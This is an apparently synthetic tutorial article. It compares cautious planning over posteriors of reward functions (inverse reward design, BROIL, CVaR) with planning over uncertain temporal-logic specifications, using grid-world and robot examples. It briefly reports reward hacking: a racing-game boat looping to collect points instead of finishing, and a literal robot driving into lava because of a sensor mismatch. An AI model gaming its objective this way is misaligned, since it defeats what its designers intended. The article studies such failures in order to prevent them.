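# Cautious planning under uncertain temporal-logic goals, compared with inverse reward design

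## Two kinds of uncertain objective, and one small example

Planning under an uncertain objective means choosing what a robot should do when people have not conveyed its task exactly. An engineer may have written a scoring rule that leaves something out, or a teacher may have demonstrated the task a dozen times in the same order without intending the order to be part of the task. Several descriptions of the task then fit the evidence, and the robot has to act before anyone has identified the right one. A cautious planner looks for behaviour that works tolerably well even if the most likely description is wrong.

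Much of the theory concerns tasks expressed as numerical rewards, which the robot tries to maximize. A task can also be expressed as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. Each run of the robot makes the formula either true or false.

### States, policies and trajectories

The usual model of the robot's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP by a set of states (one of them the initial state), a set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. For a robot on a floor plan, the states might be grid cells and the actions steps north, south, east and west. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

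A policy is the robot's rule for acting. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines the general form of a policy as a function from the whole history of states and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy always returns a single action. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, the resulting sequence of states and actions. Because transitions are random, the same policy can produce many trajectories, and the policy and MDP together determine the probability of each. If every action has exactly one outcome and the policy never randomizes, only one trajectory is possible, and "plan" can refer to either the policy or the trajectory.

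*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) calls an MDP without its rewards a "world model". The two ways of stating a task both use a world model, which does not determine which trajectories are good.

### A task as a sum, a task as a formula

In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a trajectory ξ by a list of features f(ξ), such as how many cells of each terrain it crosses. The reward is the weighted sum r(ξ; w) = w·f(ξ), where w holds a weight for each feature. In one of their experiments, a robot crosses a grid towards a target, and the designer's reward gives +1 for the target, +0.1 for a cell of dirt and −0.2 for a cell of grass. A path to the target over six cells of dirt and one of grass scores 0.6 − 0.2 + 1 = 1.4. The weights set a fixed rate of exchange between any two features, so two cells of dirt make up for one of grass, and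 ten are worth as much as the target.

Where transitions are random, the robot maximizes the expected value of the sum, called its expected return, often with later rewards discounted. For these linear rewards, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, write the expected return as w·μ, where μ is the vector of the policy's average discounted feature counts. Two policies with the same μ therefore have the same expected return for any weights w. Brown and colleagues add that linearity is less restrictive than it may seem, because a feature can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state. But some tasks also depend on how the robot reached that state, which such features don't capture.

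Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for conditions on whole sequences. Its raw material is the atomic proposition, a plain statement that is true or false in each state: let a stand for "the robot is at place a" and b for "the robot is at place b". A labelling function lists the propositions that are true in each state, and the sequence of these lists over one run is the trace of the run. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, build formulas out of propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators, X for "next" and U for "until". The other operators come from these:

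- p U q holds at a given step if q holds at that step or a later one, and p holds at every step before q does.
- F q ("eventually q") is short for true U q. It holds if q holds now or at some later step.
- G q ("always q") is short for ¬F¬q. It holds if q is true now and at every later step.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first step of the trace. F a means that the robot must eventually reach a, G ¬b means that it must never enter b, and G F a means that it must keep returning to a, as on a patrol. The formula ¬b U a means that the robot must reach a and must not enter b before then.

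That last formula is awkward to express as a reward on states, because standing at b is harmless after a visit to a but violates the formula before one, and the robot's position is the same in both cases. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) use the example of a robot setting a dinner table, which has to stack a dinner plate, a small plate and a bowl in that order. Temporal-logic goals can also require memory. Suppose the goal is F a ∧ F b and the only road from a to b leads back through the starting point. A deterministic memoryless policy always leaves the start in the same direction, so it never reaches both places. To satisfy the formula, the robot has to keep track of where it has been.

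On paper the two goals look much alike. Badings and colleagues set them side by side: find the policy with the highest expected return, or find the policy with the highest probability of satisfying a formula φ. The difference shows in what a single run can earn. Give a weight of 1 to having visited a and a weight of 1 to having visited b, and a run that reaches only a collects half of the total. Under F a ∧ F b the same run is a failure, exactly as much of one as a run that never left home. Sums can also grow where verdicts cannot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall a racing boat in a video game that looped in place collecting points instead of winning the race, whereas a second visit to a adds nothing to F a. (The bare verdict is a feature of LTL rather than of temporal logic at large. Tumova and colleagues also cover signal temporal logic, which can attach a number to how comfortably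 a run meets a requirement, or how badly it misses.)

LTL formulas apply to infinite traces, but a robot's run is finite, so we need to know when a finite run is enough to decide a formula. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) gives the standard definitions, which use prefixes. A good prefix is a finite run whose every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, and a bad prefix is one whose every infinite continuation violates it. A formula is co-safe if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, and safe if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. For example, F a is co-safe because any run that reaches a satisfies it, and G ¬b is safe because any run that reaches b violates it. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) includes the theorem that a formula is safe exactly when its negation is co-safe.

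The formula F a ∧ G ¬b is neither safe nor co-safe. A robot that stays at the start forever violates it, but the robot could still go to a at any point, so the violation has no bad prefix. A robot that has visited a and avoided b could still enter b later, so its success has no good prefix. Shah and colleagues consider only formulas of this form, a safe part joined by "and" to a co-safe part, which belong to the "Obligation" class in the hierarchy of the computer scientists Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli.

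### Doubt about the task and chance in the world

When the objective itself is unknown, a posterior over objectives gives the probability of each candidate objective after the robot has seen evidence from people. To compute it with Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that candidate were the right one, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

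For rewards, the evidence may be demonstrations of the task or a reward function written by a designer, which the robot treats as a clue to the intended reward. Either can leave much about the intended reward uncertain. In the main example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer designs a reward for a robot that she expects to meet only grass and dirt. A reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would lead to the same behaviour on that ground, so both remain plausible when the robot first comes across lava.

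Formulas raise the same difficulty. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) infers a probability distribution over LTL formulas from demonstrations labeled acceptable or unacceptable. Shah and colleagues imagine a learner who sees a teacher put down the dishes before the cutlery every time. This order could be a social convention or a coincidence, and they argue that an ideal learner would keep considering both hypotheses while doing the task. The input to their planning problem is such a distribution over finitely many formulas.

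A posterior assigns probability only to the listed candidates, so caution among them does not protect against a missing one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which they do not expect to perform well unless the prior gives weight to the true reward or a reasonable approximation of it.

Uncertainty about which objective is right differs from the randomness already in the MDP. Badings and colleagues explain the usual distinction with a car. If a driver applies the same force to the accelerator many times, the car will not reach the same speed every time. This variability in the process itself is aleatoric uncertainty. If we know only that the car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg, our uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge, and weighing the car reduces it. Uncertainty about the objective is also epistemic, and more evidence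 from people reduces it.

Uncertainty about the environment and uncertainty about the goal are easy to confuse because both are expressed as probabilities. Suppose a robot knows it has to reach b, but a door on the way jams one time in five. Its chance of success is 0.8. Now suppose the door never jams, but there is a probability of 0.2 that the person wanted b left alone. The chance of success is again 0.8. Over a hundred runs, the jamming door causes about twenty failures. With the uncertain instruction, either all hundred runs are right or all hundred are wrong, however reliable the door is.

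Epistemic uncertainty can concern the world as well as the task. The robust MDPs that Suilen and colleagues survey replace known transition probabilities with a set of possible ones, and the planner prepares for the worst member of the set. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the LTL formula is given and the agent holds a belief about the unknown environment, which is nearly the reverse of the situation here. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) address uncertainty in demonstrations that sensor faults or data loss have corrupted. Some methods guard against several sources of uncertainty at once. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) applies a single risk measure to the total return, which covers both uncertainty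 about the MDP and randomness within it.

Cautious planning over a posterior of objectives guards against a narrower risk, that of being wrong about what people want. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) ask how an agent should act if it has epistemic uncertainty over its objective function. They contrast this with earlier work on risk, where the reward is known and only the transitions are random. The simplest way to keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate is to use an example with deterministic transitions.

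### A robot, two places and three formulas

A robot can visit two places, a and b, and its movements never fail. From what people have shown it, it has arrived at three candidate formulas:

- φ1 = F a, with probability 0.5. The robot should visit a, and b does not matter.
- φ2 = F a ∧ F b, with probability 0.3. It should visit both.
- φ3 = F a ∧ G ¬b, with probability 0.2. It should visit a and never enter b.

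The candidate formulas differ about b but not about a. Movement never fails, so each plan produces a single trace, and each formula is either true or false of that trace. Plan A goes to a and stays there. Plan AB visits a, then b, and stops.

| Plan | φ1 (0.5) | φ2 (0.3) | φ3 (0.2) | Total probability of the formulas satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: visit a only | yes | no | yes | 0.7 |
| AB: visit a and b | yes | yes | no | 0.8 |
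| Stay at the start | no | no | no | 0 |

No plan satisfies all three formulas, because φ2 requires visiting b, which φ3 forbids. Visiting b and then a satisfies the same formulas as AB, and visiting only b satisfies none of the three.

Half of the probability, the part assigned to φ1, does not affect the choice between A and AB, because any run that reaches a satisfies φ1. Such a run also satisfies exactly one of φ2 and φ3, so the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 comes entirely from the difference between 0.3 and 0.2. Plan A also leaves more options open during execution, because a robot waiting at a can still go on to b, however long it has waited, whereas stepping onto b makes φ3 permanently false.

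These numbers do not yet determine what a careful robot should do. Methods for making such choices under uncertain rewards include inverse reward design (IRD), which treats the designer's reward as evidence about the intended one, and Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), which balances average performance against performance under the least favourable hypotheses. For uncertain formulas, there is Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS), the framework of Shah and colleagues. The reward methods were developed for sums, which can be averaged and traded off against each other, whereas a formula is only satisfied or violated on each run. Which lessons from uncertain rewards also hold for uncertain formulas?

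## Cautious planning over a posterior of reward functions

To be cautious about rewards, a robot must first infer a posterior over reward functions from what people have provided, then choose a policy that does tolerably well across that posterior. Inverse reward design does both. The inference step affects the robot's behaviour more than one might expect, because the planner can hedge only against uncertainty that remains in the posterior.

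### A written reward as evidence

An engineer usually writes a reward function with a particular environment in mind, adjusting the numbers until the robot's behaviour there, real or imagined, looks right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this function the proxy reward and write its weights as w̃, to distinguish them from the weights w* of the reward she intends. Their central assumption is that she is more likely to write a proxy the higher the true reward of the behaviour it produces in the training environment M̃. They do not assume that the proxy produces good behaviour in other environments.

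Turning this into a probability requires a model of how the robot will respond to a proxy. The designer, they assume, expects approximately optimal behaviour: a trajectory ξ occurs with probability proportional to exp(w̃·f(ξ)), so higher-scoring trajectories are more likely but none is impossible. Averaging the features over this distribution gives a vector f̃, the feature counts that w̃ produces in M̃. The probability that she writes w̃ is then

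P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w*·f(ξ)]) = exp(β w*·f̃).

β measures how good the designer is at reward design. If one proxy leads to a true reward of 3 in training and another to 2, a designer with β = 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to write the better one, and a designer with β = 5 is about 148 times as likely. With β = 0 she writes proxies at random, and the robot learns nothing from them. The proxy enters the right-hand side only through f̃, so two proxies that produce the same behaviour in training are equally likely, even if they would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

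Bayes' rule inverts the model. For a candidate w, with prior probability P(w),

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·f̃) / Z̃(w), where Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β w·f̃′) dw̃′.

The integral runs over every proxy w̃′ that the designer could have written, and f̃′ stands for the feature counts each would have produced. This normalizing constant has to stay because it depends on w, whereas in many applications of Bayes' rule the constant is the same for all candidates and can be ignored. Suppose a candidate adds 100 points to every trajectory in the training environment. The numerator becomes enormous, but it would for any proxy, so the designer's choice of w̃ is no evidence for that candidate. Dividing by Z̃(w) cancels the 100 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version: adding a constant vector to all the features leaves the posterior unchanged.

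Unfortunately Z̃(w) is very hard to compute. There are infinitely many alternative proxies, or at best a large finite set, and finding f̃′ for just one of them means solving a planning problem. Two approximations get around this. One draws a finite sample of proxies, plans with each, and replaces the integral with a sum. (Including the candidate w itself in the sum helped in practice.) The other integrates over trajectories instead of proxies:

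Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·f(ξ)) dξ)^β.

This substitution gives the same posterior as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an existing method for inferring rewards from demonstrations. The robot plans in M̃ with the proxy, records the resulting feature counts f̃, and proceeds as if it had watched β expert demonstrations with those counts, where β is larger for a better designer. The approximation is reasonable because, under the central assumption, a proxy only gives information about which behaviour is good in the training environment.

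### Why the weight on lava stays uncertain

Training without lava leaves the weight on lava undetermined. The lava entry of f(ξ) is zero for every trajectory the robot could take in such an environment, so it is also zero in f̃ and in every f̃′. The candidate's weight on lava therefore multiplies zero throughout the numerator and normalizer. Candidates that give lava −10 and +10 but agree on every other weight fit the evidence equally well, even if the designer wrote 0 for lava in her proxy. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior.

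Perfectly correlated features cause a related problem. Suppose two sensors always agree in training, so that on every trajectory both features have the same value x. Their joint contribution to the reward is w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x, so the evidence constrains only the sum of the two weights. If the sensors later disagree, the robot has no reason to trust one over the other, even if the designer put all the weight on the first.

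The width of the posterior depends on the training environment as much as on the designer, and more varied environments narrow it. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each of several environments, and the method multiplies their likelihoods together. In user studies in a grid world and on a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom, writing separate proxies took on average 51.4% less time than tuning one reward for all the environments. The result also had 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the shortfall from the best that any plan could have achieved. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, which is also when a single environment leaves the most about the reward undetermined.

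### From the average reward to the worst case

With the posterior in hand, Ratner and colleagues choose the trajectory with the highest expected reward, and they acknowledge that this disregards the uncertainty. The reason is a line of algebra. Reward is linear in the weights, so

E[w·f(ξ)] = E[w]·f(ξ),

where both expectations are over the posterior. Planning for the expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, as if the robot were certain of them. If the posterior for lava is wide but centred on zero, the robot treats lava as harmless ground, exactly as the literal proxy with a zero weight would have had it do. All the work of inferring a spread has no effect on the plan.

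Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a finite set of weight vectors w₁, …, w_N from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose worst score is highest:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of min over i of wᵢ·f(ξ).

A route over lava now has to answer to whichever sampled candidate dislikes lava most, and a route that avoids it usually doesn't. The minimum applies to the score of the whole trajectory, so a single candidate has to account for everything along the way. Suppose one candidate gives lava −10 and marsh 0, and another gives lava 0 and marsh −10. A route that crosses one cell of each scores −10 under either candidate, so its worst case is −10. (Taking the minimum afresh at each time step would give −20, a harsher rule to which robust MDPs will return.)

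The rule makes planning harder to compute. In an ordinary MDP, the robot can value each step separately and add up the results. Here, the value of the next cell depends on which candidate gives the whole trajectory its lowest score, so the standard step-by-step algorithms do not apply directly. The candidates' scores also need a common zero, because adding a constant to one candidate's scores can change which candidate is the worst.

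### Lavaland

To test the combination, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a grid world called Lavaland, with four kinds of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. The true objective is to reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measure how often the robot touches lava at all, as a share of test runs, and compare it with a robot that maximizes the proxy literally.

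In the side-effect condition, which is the simplest, the robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, and the experimenters pick the proxy at random. Since no training map contains lava, the robot cannot rely on the weight for the lava feature.

In the reward-hacking condition, the robot has six features, three from each of two sensors. Both sensors identify grass, dirt and target correctly in training. On the test maps, one sensor identifies lava as the target and the other identifies it as grass. A literal robot whose proxy favours the first sensor will head for a nearby patch of lava. The cautious robot goes to the place that both sensors identify as the target.

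Those two conditions are somewhat artificial, because a designer who forgot about lava would be unlikely to have built features that detect it. The third setting therefore hides the terrain type, and each cell instead produces 50 numbers drawn from a normal distribution specific to its terrain. The designer can convey the weights given earlier for target, dirt and grass in two ways. She can fit a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the raw observations, or she can train a classifier for the three known terrains and apply the weights to its output. Neither method gives the robot an explicit representation of lava.

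With the ready-made terrain features, the robot using IRD touched lava in a smaller share of runs than the literal robot, in both the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions. The pattern was essentially the same when the robot learned from raw observations. Lava looks unlike anything in training, and rewards that penalize it are as probable as the one the designer specified, so a robot that plans for the worst case avoids it. All the methods had much more trouble with classifier features. The classifier must assign each lava cell to one of its three classes, and when a map has several lava cells, there is a fair chance that it labels at least one as the target. Inference also gets worse, because the robot reasons about terrain that the classifier, a non-linear step, has already sorted into the wrong categories.

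The experiment varied whether the robot took the proxy literally and which approximation of the normalizer it used. No robot inferred the posterior and then planned with the average reward function, so the results don't separate the benefit of the inference from that of the worst-case rule. For lava with a prior centred on zero, the algebra above suggests that the worst-case rule is necessary. No human designers took part in the experiment. Inverse Reward Design leaves human-subject studies to future work, along with errors more systematic than its model allows.

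### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The worst-case rule uses the posterior's probabilities only to draw the sample. Once sampled, a candidate with a probability of 1% can rule out a trajectory just as one with a probability of 50% can. Whether an unlikely candidate is sampled depends partly on luck. A candidate with a probability of 5% appears at least once among 10 samples about 40% of the time, and among 100 samples more than 99% of the time. Drawing more samples therefore makes the robot more cautious, even though it has no new information about the task.

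One alternative is to subtract a penalty for spread in the sampled rewards. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines the IRD posterior with questions to the designer, asked over batches of environments. Its planner can score each state either by its worst sampled reward or by the average minus a multiple of the variance. The variance penalty lowers a state's score for unusually high rewards as much as for unusually low ones, so a terrain worth either 0 or +100 would look riskier than one worth either 0 or −20.

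Brown and colleagues borrow two measures from finance that consider only the bad side. Let X be the score of a policy, which is uncertain because the reward is uncertain, and let α be a level between 0 and 1, typically 0.9 or higher. The value at risk is the score that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least α:

VaR_α[X] = sup{x : P(X ≥ x) ≥ α}.

The conditional value at risk, CVaR_α, is the average score over the worst 1−α share of the probability. In both cases higher is better.

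A distribution from Javed and colleagues makes a convenient example. In one of their navigation tasks a gray region lies between the robot and its goal, and it might be easy grass or grass that hides mud and holes. They express the doubt with five possible values for the region:

| Value of the gray region | −500 | −40 | 0 | +40 | +50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

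The mean is +5, so a robot that plans on the average reward goes straight through the region. At α = 0.9 the value at risk (VaR) is 0, because the region is worth 0 or more with probability exactly 0.9. The worst tenth of the distribution is split equally between −500 and −40, so the CVaR is −270. If the worst value were −5,000 instead of −500, the VaR would still be 0, but the CVaR would fall to −2,520. Brown and colleagues reject VaR as an objective partly because it doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes beyond the threshold are. Another reason is that finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is known and probably none exists.

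For continuous distributions, CVaR is the average of X given that X is no greater than VaR_α. Applied to the table, this definition gives the wrong answer. The outcomes no greater than 0 have a total probability of 0.3, and their average is −90. Posteriors over rewards usually come as a finite set of samples, so they have exactly this problem. Brown and colleagues use a definition due to Rockafellar and Uryasev that works for any distribution:

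CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of ( σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1−α) ),

where (y)₊ is y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. Setting σ = 0 in the example gives 0 − (0.05 × 500 + 0.05 × 40)/0.1 = −270, and no other σ does better. The formula chooses a threshold σ and charges the policy for its average shortfall below the threshold, scaled up by 1/(1−α).

Conventions for CVaR vary. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies CVaR to a posterior over both transitions and rewards, also averages the low end and notes that work on losses averages the high end instead. Some authors use α for the share of probability in the tail, so their α = 0.01 corresponds to α = 0.99 here.

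### BROIL's objective as a linear program

A robot that cares only about its worst percentile can become uselessly timid, and Brown and colleagues cite reports of an autonomous car that would not merge onto a busy road. BROIL accordingly maximizes a mixture,

λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1−λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)],

where λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 the robot plans on the average reward, and with λ = 0 it considers only the tail. The function ψ(π, R) is the score of policy π when the reward is R. In the basic version it is the expected return, and a second version subtracts the return of a demonstrator. The randomness of individual runs has already averaged out inside ψ, so the CVaR measures only doubt about the reward.

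The mixture behaves sensibly on the gray region. Suppose α = 0.9 and a detour scores −20 whatever the truth about the grass. Crossing scores 5λ − 270(1−λ), so the robot crosses only if λ is greater than about 0.91. With N equally weighted samples, setting λ = 0 and raising α above 1 − 1/N turns the objective into the worst case over the samples. IRD's rule is therefore a limiting case, apart from the choice between trajectories and policies.

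To optimize this, BROIL describes a policy by its occupancies instead of its action probabilities. The occupancy u(s, a) is the expected number of times that the robot is in state s and takes action a, with later visits discounted by a factor γ per step. A set of non-negative numbers u(s, a) describes a possible policy exactly when the flow through every state balances:

Σ_a u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′).

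The left side is the total discounted time the robot spends in s. The right side is the probability p₀(s) of starting there plus the discounted flow arriving from other states. These equations are linear in u. The policy recovered from u takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a)/Σ_{a′} u(s, a′).

Now take N sampled rewards R₁, …, R_N with probabilities p₁, …, p_N. The return under the i-th reward is

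ρᵢ(u) = Σ_{s,a} Rᵢ(s, a) u(s, a),

the reward for each state and action multiplied by how often the policy incurs it. The policy itself may randomize, and the environment may be random too, but for every sampled reward the return is linear in the same occupancies. Everything else follows from this. The expected return Σ pᵢρᵢ(u) is a weighted sum of linear functions, hence linear. The shortfalls (σ − ρᵢ(u))₊ in the CVaR formula have a kink at zero, and a standard device removes it: introduce a variable zᵢ for each sample and require that zᵢ ≥ 0 and zᵢ ≥ σ − ρᵢ(u). Since larger values of zᵢ only lower the objective, the optimizer will push each one down to the shortfall. The whole problem becomes

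maximize λ Σ pᵢρᵢ(u) + (1−λ)( σ − Σ pᵢzᵢ / (1−α) )

over u, z and σ, subject to the flow equations, u ≥ 0, and the two conditions on each zᵢ.

This is a linear program, which standard software can solve in polynomial time. The number of variables grows with the number of state-action pairs plus the number of samples, not with their product. On a grid of 3,600 states, Brown and colleagues report an average of 119 seconds on a laptop, once the reward distribution was available. The program does not need rectangularity, the usual assumption in robust MDPs that an adversary can pick the unknown parameters separately in each state. Each sampled reward applies to the entire policy, as in IRD's trajectory-wide rule.

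### The machine that may need new parts

Brown and colleagues first try the program on a problem from the robust-MDP literature. A factory has many machines that each pass through four states as they age, and in each state the factory can replace parts or do nothing. The cost of replacing parts has a normal distribution. The cost of doing nothing has a gamma distribution, which is low on average but has a long tail that lengthens as the machine ages. There are no demonstrations, so the reward distribution is a prior. They draw 2,000 reward functions from it and solve the program with γ = 0.95 and α = 0.99. By the count above, the program's variables are 8 occupancies, 2,000 shortfalls and σ.

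At λ = 1 the policy never replaces anything, because doing nothing costs less on average in every state. At λ = 0 it always replaces parts in the oldest state and does so with some probability in the second and third. Between these extremes, the probability of replacement rises as λ falls. In the paper's results, a small reduction in expected return greatly improves CVaR, and the policies with λ below 1 have much smaller tails.

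Randomizing can help a cautious planner when several reward functions are possible, whereas in an ordinary MDP with a known reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, doing nothing costs 0 and replacing costs 8. Under the second, doing nothing costs 12 and replacing costs 4. Each action costs 6 on average, but the worst case is 12 for doing nothing and 8 for replacing. A policy that replaces with probability 3/4 has an expected cost of 6 under both hypotheses, so its worst-case expected cost is also 6. Mixing the actions helps because they do badly under different hypotheses, much as diversifying reduces the risk of a portfolio.

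The hedge depends on counting expected costs. Each of the factory's decisions costs 0 or 8 if the first hypothesis is true, and 12 or 4 if the second is, but never 6. For a factory with many machines, it is reasonable to care about the average, since the actual cost per machine will come close to it. A robot that performs a delicate task only once gets no such protection by tossing a coin.

The sampled estimates may also be unreliable, because with α = 0.99 only the worst 20 of the 2,000 sampled rewards determine a policy's CVaR. In *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) bound the error of CVaR estimates from samples. The bound is inversely proportional to the share of probability in the tail, so it is ten times larger for a 1% tail than for a 10% tail. In the best case they cover, where the variance is finite, the bound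 shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it would take a hundred times as many samples to compensate. They also prove that when losses are heavy-tailed, a single observation can sometimes change which decision looks best, even if one option is clearly better. This second result doesn't apply to the machine problem, because the tails of its gamma and normal distributions are too light, but it might apply to a posterior that allows rare catastrophes of almost any size.

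### Policy gradients, and a fairer test of caution

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed and colleagues drop both requirements by improving a policy gradually from experience, with what reinforcement learning calls a policy gradient. At each round the robot runs its current policy and scores the same batch of runs under all N sampled rewards. Finding the best threshold σ takes only a check of the N resulting returns. The update then gives the i-th reward a weight of

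pᵢ · ( λ + (1−λ)/(1−α) · [its return is at or below σ] ),

where the bracket is 1 if true and 0 otherwise. Rewards under which the policy currently does badly thus receive extra weight. The method needs no more runs than an ordinary policy gradient, just more scoring.

In the task with the gray region, the robot went straight through the region at high λ, partly avoided it at λ = 0.45, and took the long way round at low λ. The policy trained with extreme caution (λ = 0) was worse than the one trained with λ = 0.2 in both expected return and CVaR, apparently because updates that depend on a few bad hypotheses are unstable.

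These experiments also include the comparison missing from Lavaland. Bayesian REX, an earlier method, infers a posterior over rewards from people's preferences between demonstrations, then maximizes the average reward under that posterior. Policy-gradient BROIL used the same kind of posterior but planned cautiously. In one task, a robot arm had to move its tip to a target, and a region that no demonstration had entered was sometimes in the way. The posterior weight on that region ranged from −1 to +1, much like the weight on lava, but its average was positive. The average-reward policy spent 13.5 steps per episode in the region, and the cautious policy spent 1.7. The average-reward policy spent 94.5 steps on the target and the cautious policy 102.0, a small difference given how widely episodes varied.

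In a trash-collecting task, caution even raised performance. The cautious robot collected 8.4 pieces per episode, against 1.6 for the robot that maximized average reward over the posterior. The demonstrations had left it unclear whether people valued picking up trash or merely staying in the white area where the trash lay. On average, the posterior gave the two about equal weight, so the average-reward robot could score well just by staying there. But many individual hypotheses gave the white area a negative weight, and to do well under those too, a policy had to pick up trash. Javed and colleagues report the result for the best value of λ they tried (0.8), but a robot without access to the true reward could not choose λ in the same way.

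### Recent work: larger posteriors, or none

Optimizing the policy is often the cheaper half of the problem. The usual way of sampling a reward posterior from demonstrations requires solving an MDP for every proposed sample, which confines it to small problems. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the direction of the computation. They learn a distribution over optimal Q-values, where Q*(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a in state s, and obtain the reward by subtraction:

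R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)].

Computing rewards from Q-values takes one step, whereas computing Q-values from rewards takes a full planning run. The method can learn from raw pixels, which its authors describe as a first for Bayesian inference of rewards. They also use the posterior to derive risk-averse policies, including ones based on CVaR. The speed comes from approximating the posterior with normal distributions. This is a compromise for a planner that depends on the tail, because the mean and variance of a normal distribution determine its tail. A posterior like the one for the gray region, mostly favourable with a small chance of disaster, does not have the shape of a normal distribution.

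Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do without a posterior altogether. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation r with the proxy on the states and actions visited by some trusted reference policy, and they maximize the return under the worst reward that meets this condition. The adversary's best choice has a closed form. With the proxy and the true reward both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the guaranteed return of a policy π is

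r · E_π[proxy] − √(1−r²) · √(χ² − E_π[proxy]²),

where χ² measures how far the occupancies of π are from those of the reference policy. At r = 1 the penalty vanishes and the robot trusts the proxy. As r falls, it pays more for straying from familiar behaviour. In five environments, the resulting policies had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalizes the same distance but optimizes a fixed proxy.

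The formula's guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states the reference policy visits. A correlation measured on those states doesn't limit the reward anywhere else, so the adversary can make an unvisited state arbitrarily bad. In IRD, the prior sets that limit. If the prior allows a penalty of at most 10 points per cell of lava, a cautious robot will still cross a single cell to avoid losing 50 points elsewhere. Without a prior or some other bound, no gain would justify the crossing. Liu and colleagues also offer a version for rewards that are linear in known features, where evidence about grass in one place applies to grass in another. Even in that version, lava that no training run has touched would remain unconstrained unless something else bounds its weight.

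## Planning over a posterior of temporal formulas

If the teacher in the table-setting example puts the dishes down first five times in a row, how strongly this favours a rule over a coincidence depends on how often a teacher without a rule would produce the same order by accident. Any method that infers formulas from demonstrations has to assume something about such accidents, and that assumption largely determines how much uncertainty the planner has to handle.

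### Formulas from a template

LTL has infinitely many formulas, and most of them are useless as descriptions of a task. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, therefore consider only formulas of the form φ_global ∧ φ_eventual ∧ φ_order. Each part joins simple clauses of one type:

- A global clause, G τ, requires the proposition τ to stay true throughout. At the dinner table, the demonstrator's wrists must stay clear of a centrepiece.
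- An eventual clause, π_w → F ω_w, requires the robot to finish subtask w if the occasion calls for it. Here π_w means that the meal needs, say, the bowl, and ω_w means that the bowl is in place.
- An order clause, π_v → (¬ω_w U ω_v), forbids finishing w before v.

An engineer supplies the propositions and the list of possible subtasks. The robot then learns a formula just by choosing which global clauses, required subtasks and ordered pairs to include. All three candidates in the two-place robot example fit the template if "not at b" is among the possible global clauses.

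The prior includes each possible global or eventual clause with probability 0.8. For the order clauses, Shah and colleagues offer three priors. The first arranges all the subtasks in a single random sequence. The second cuts a random sequence into separate chains, with a 0.3 chance of a cut after each subtask, and imposes no order between chains. The third arranges the subtasks in trees, where a subtask must come before its descendants but siblings can come in any order.

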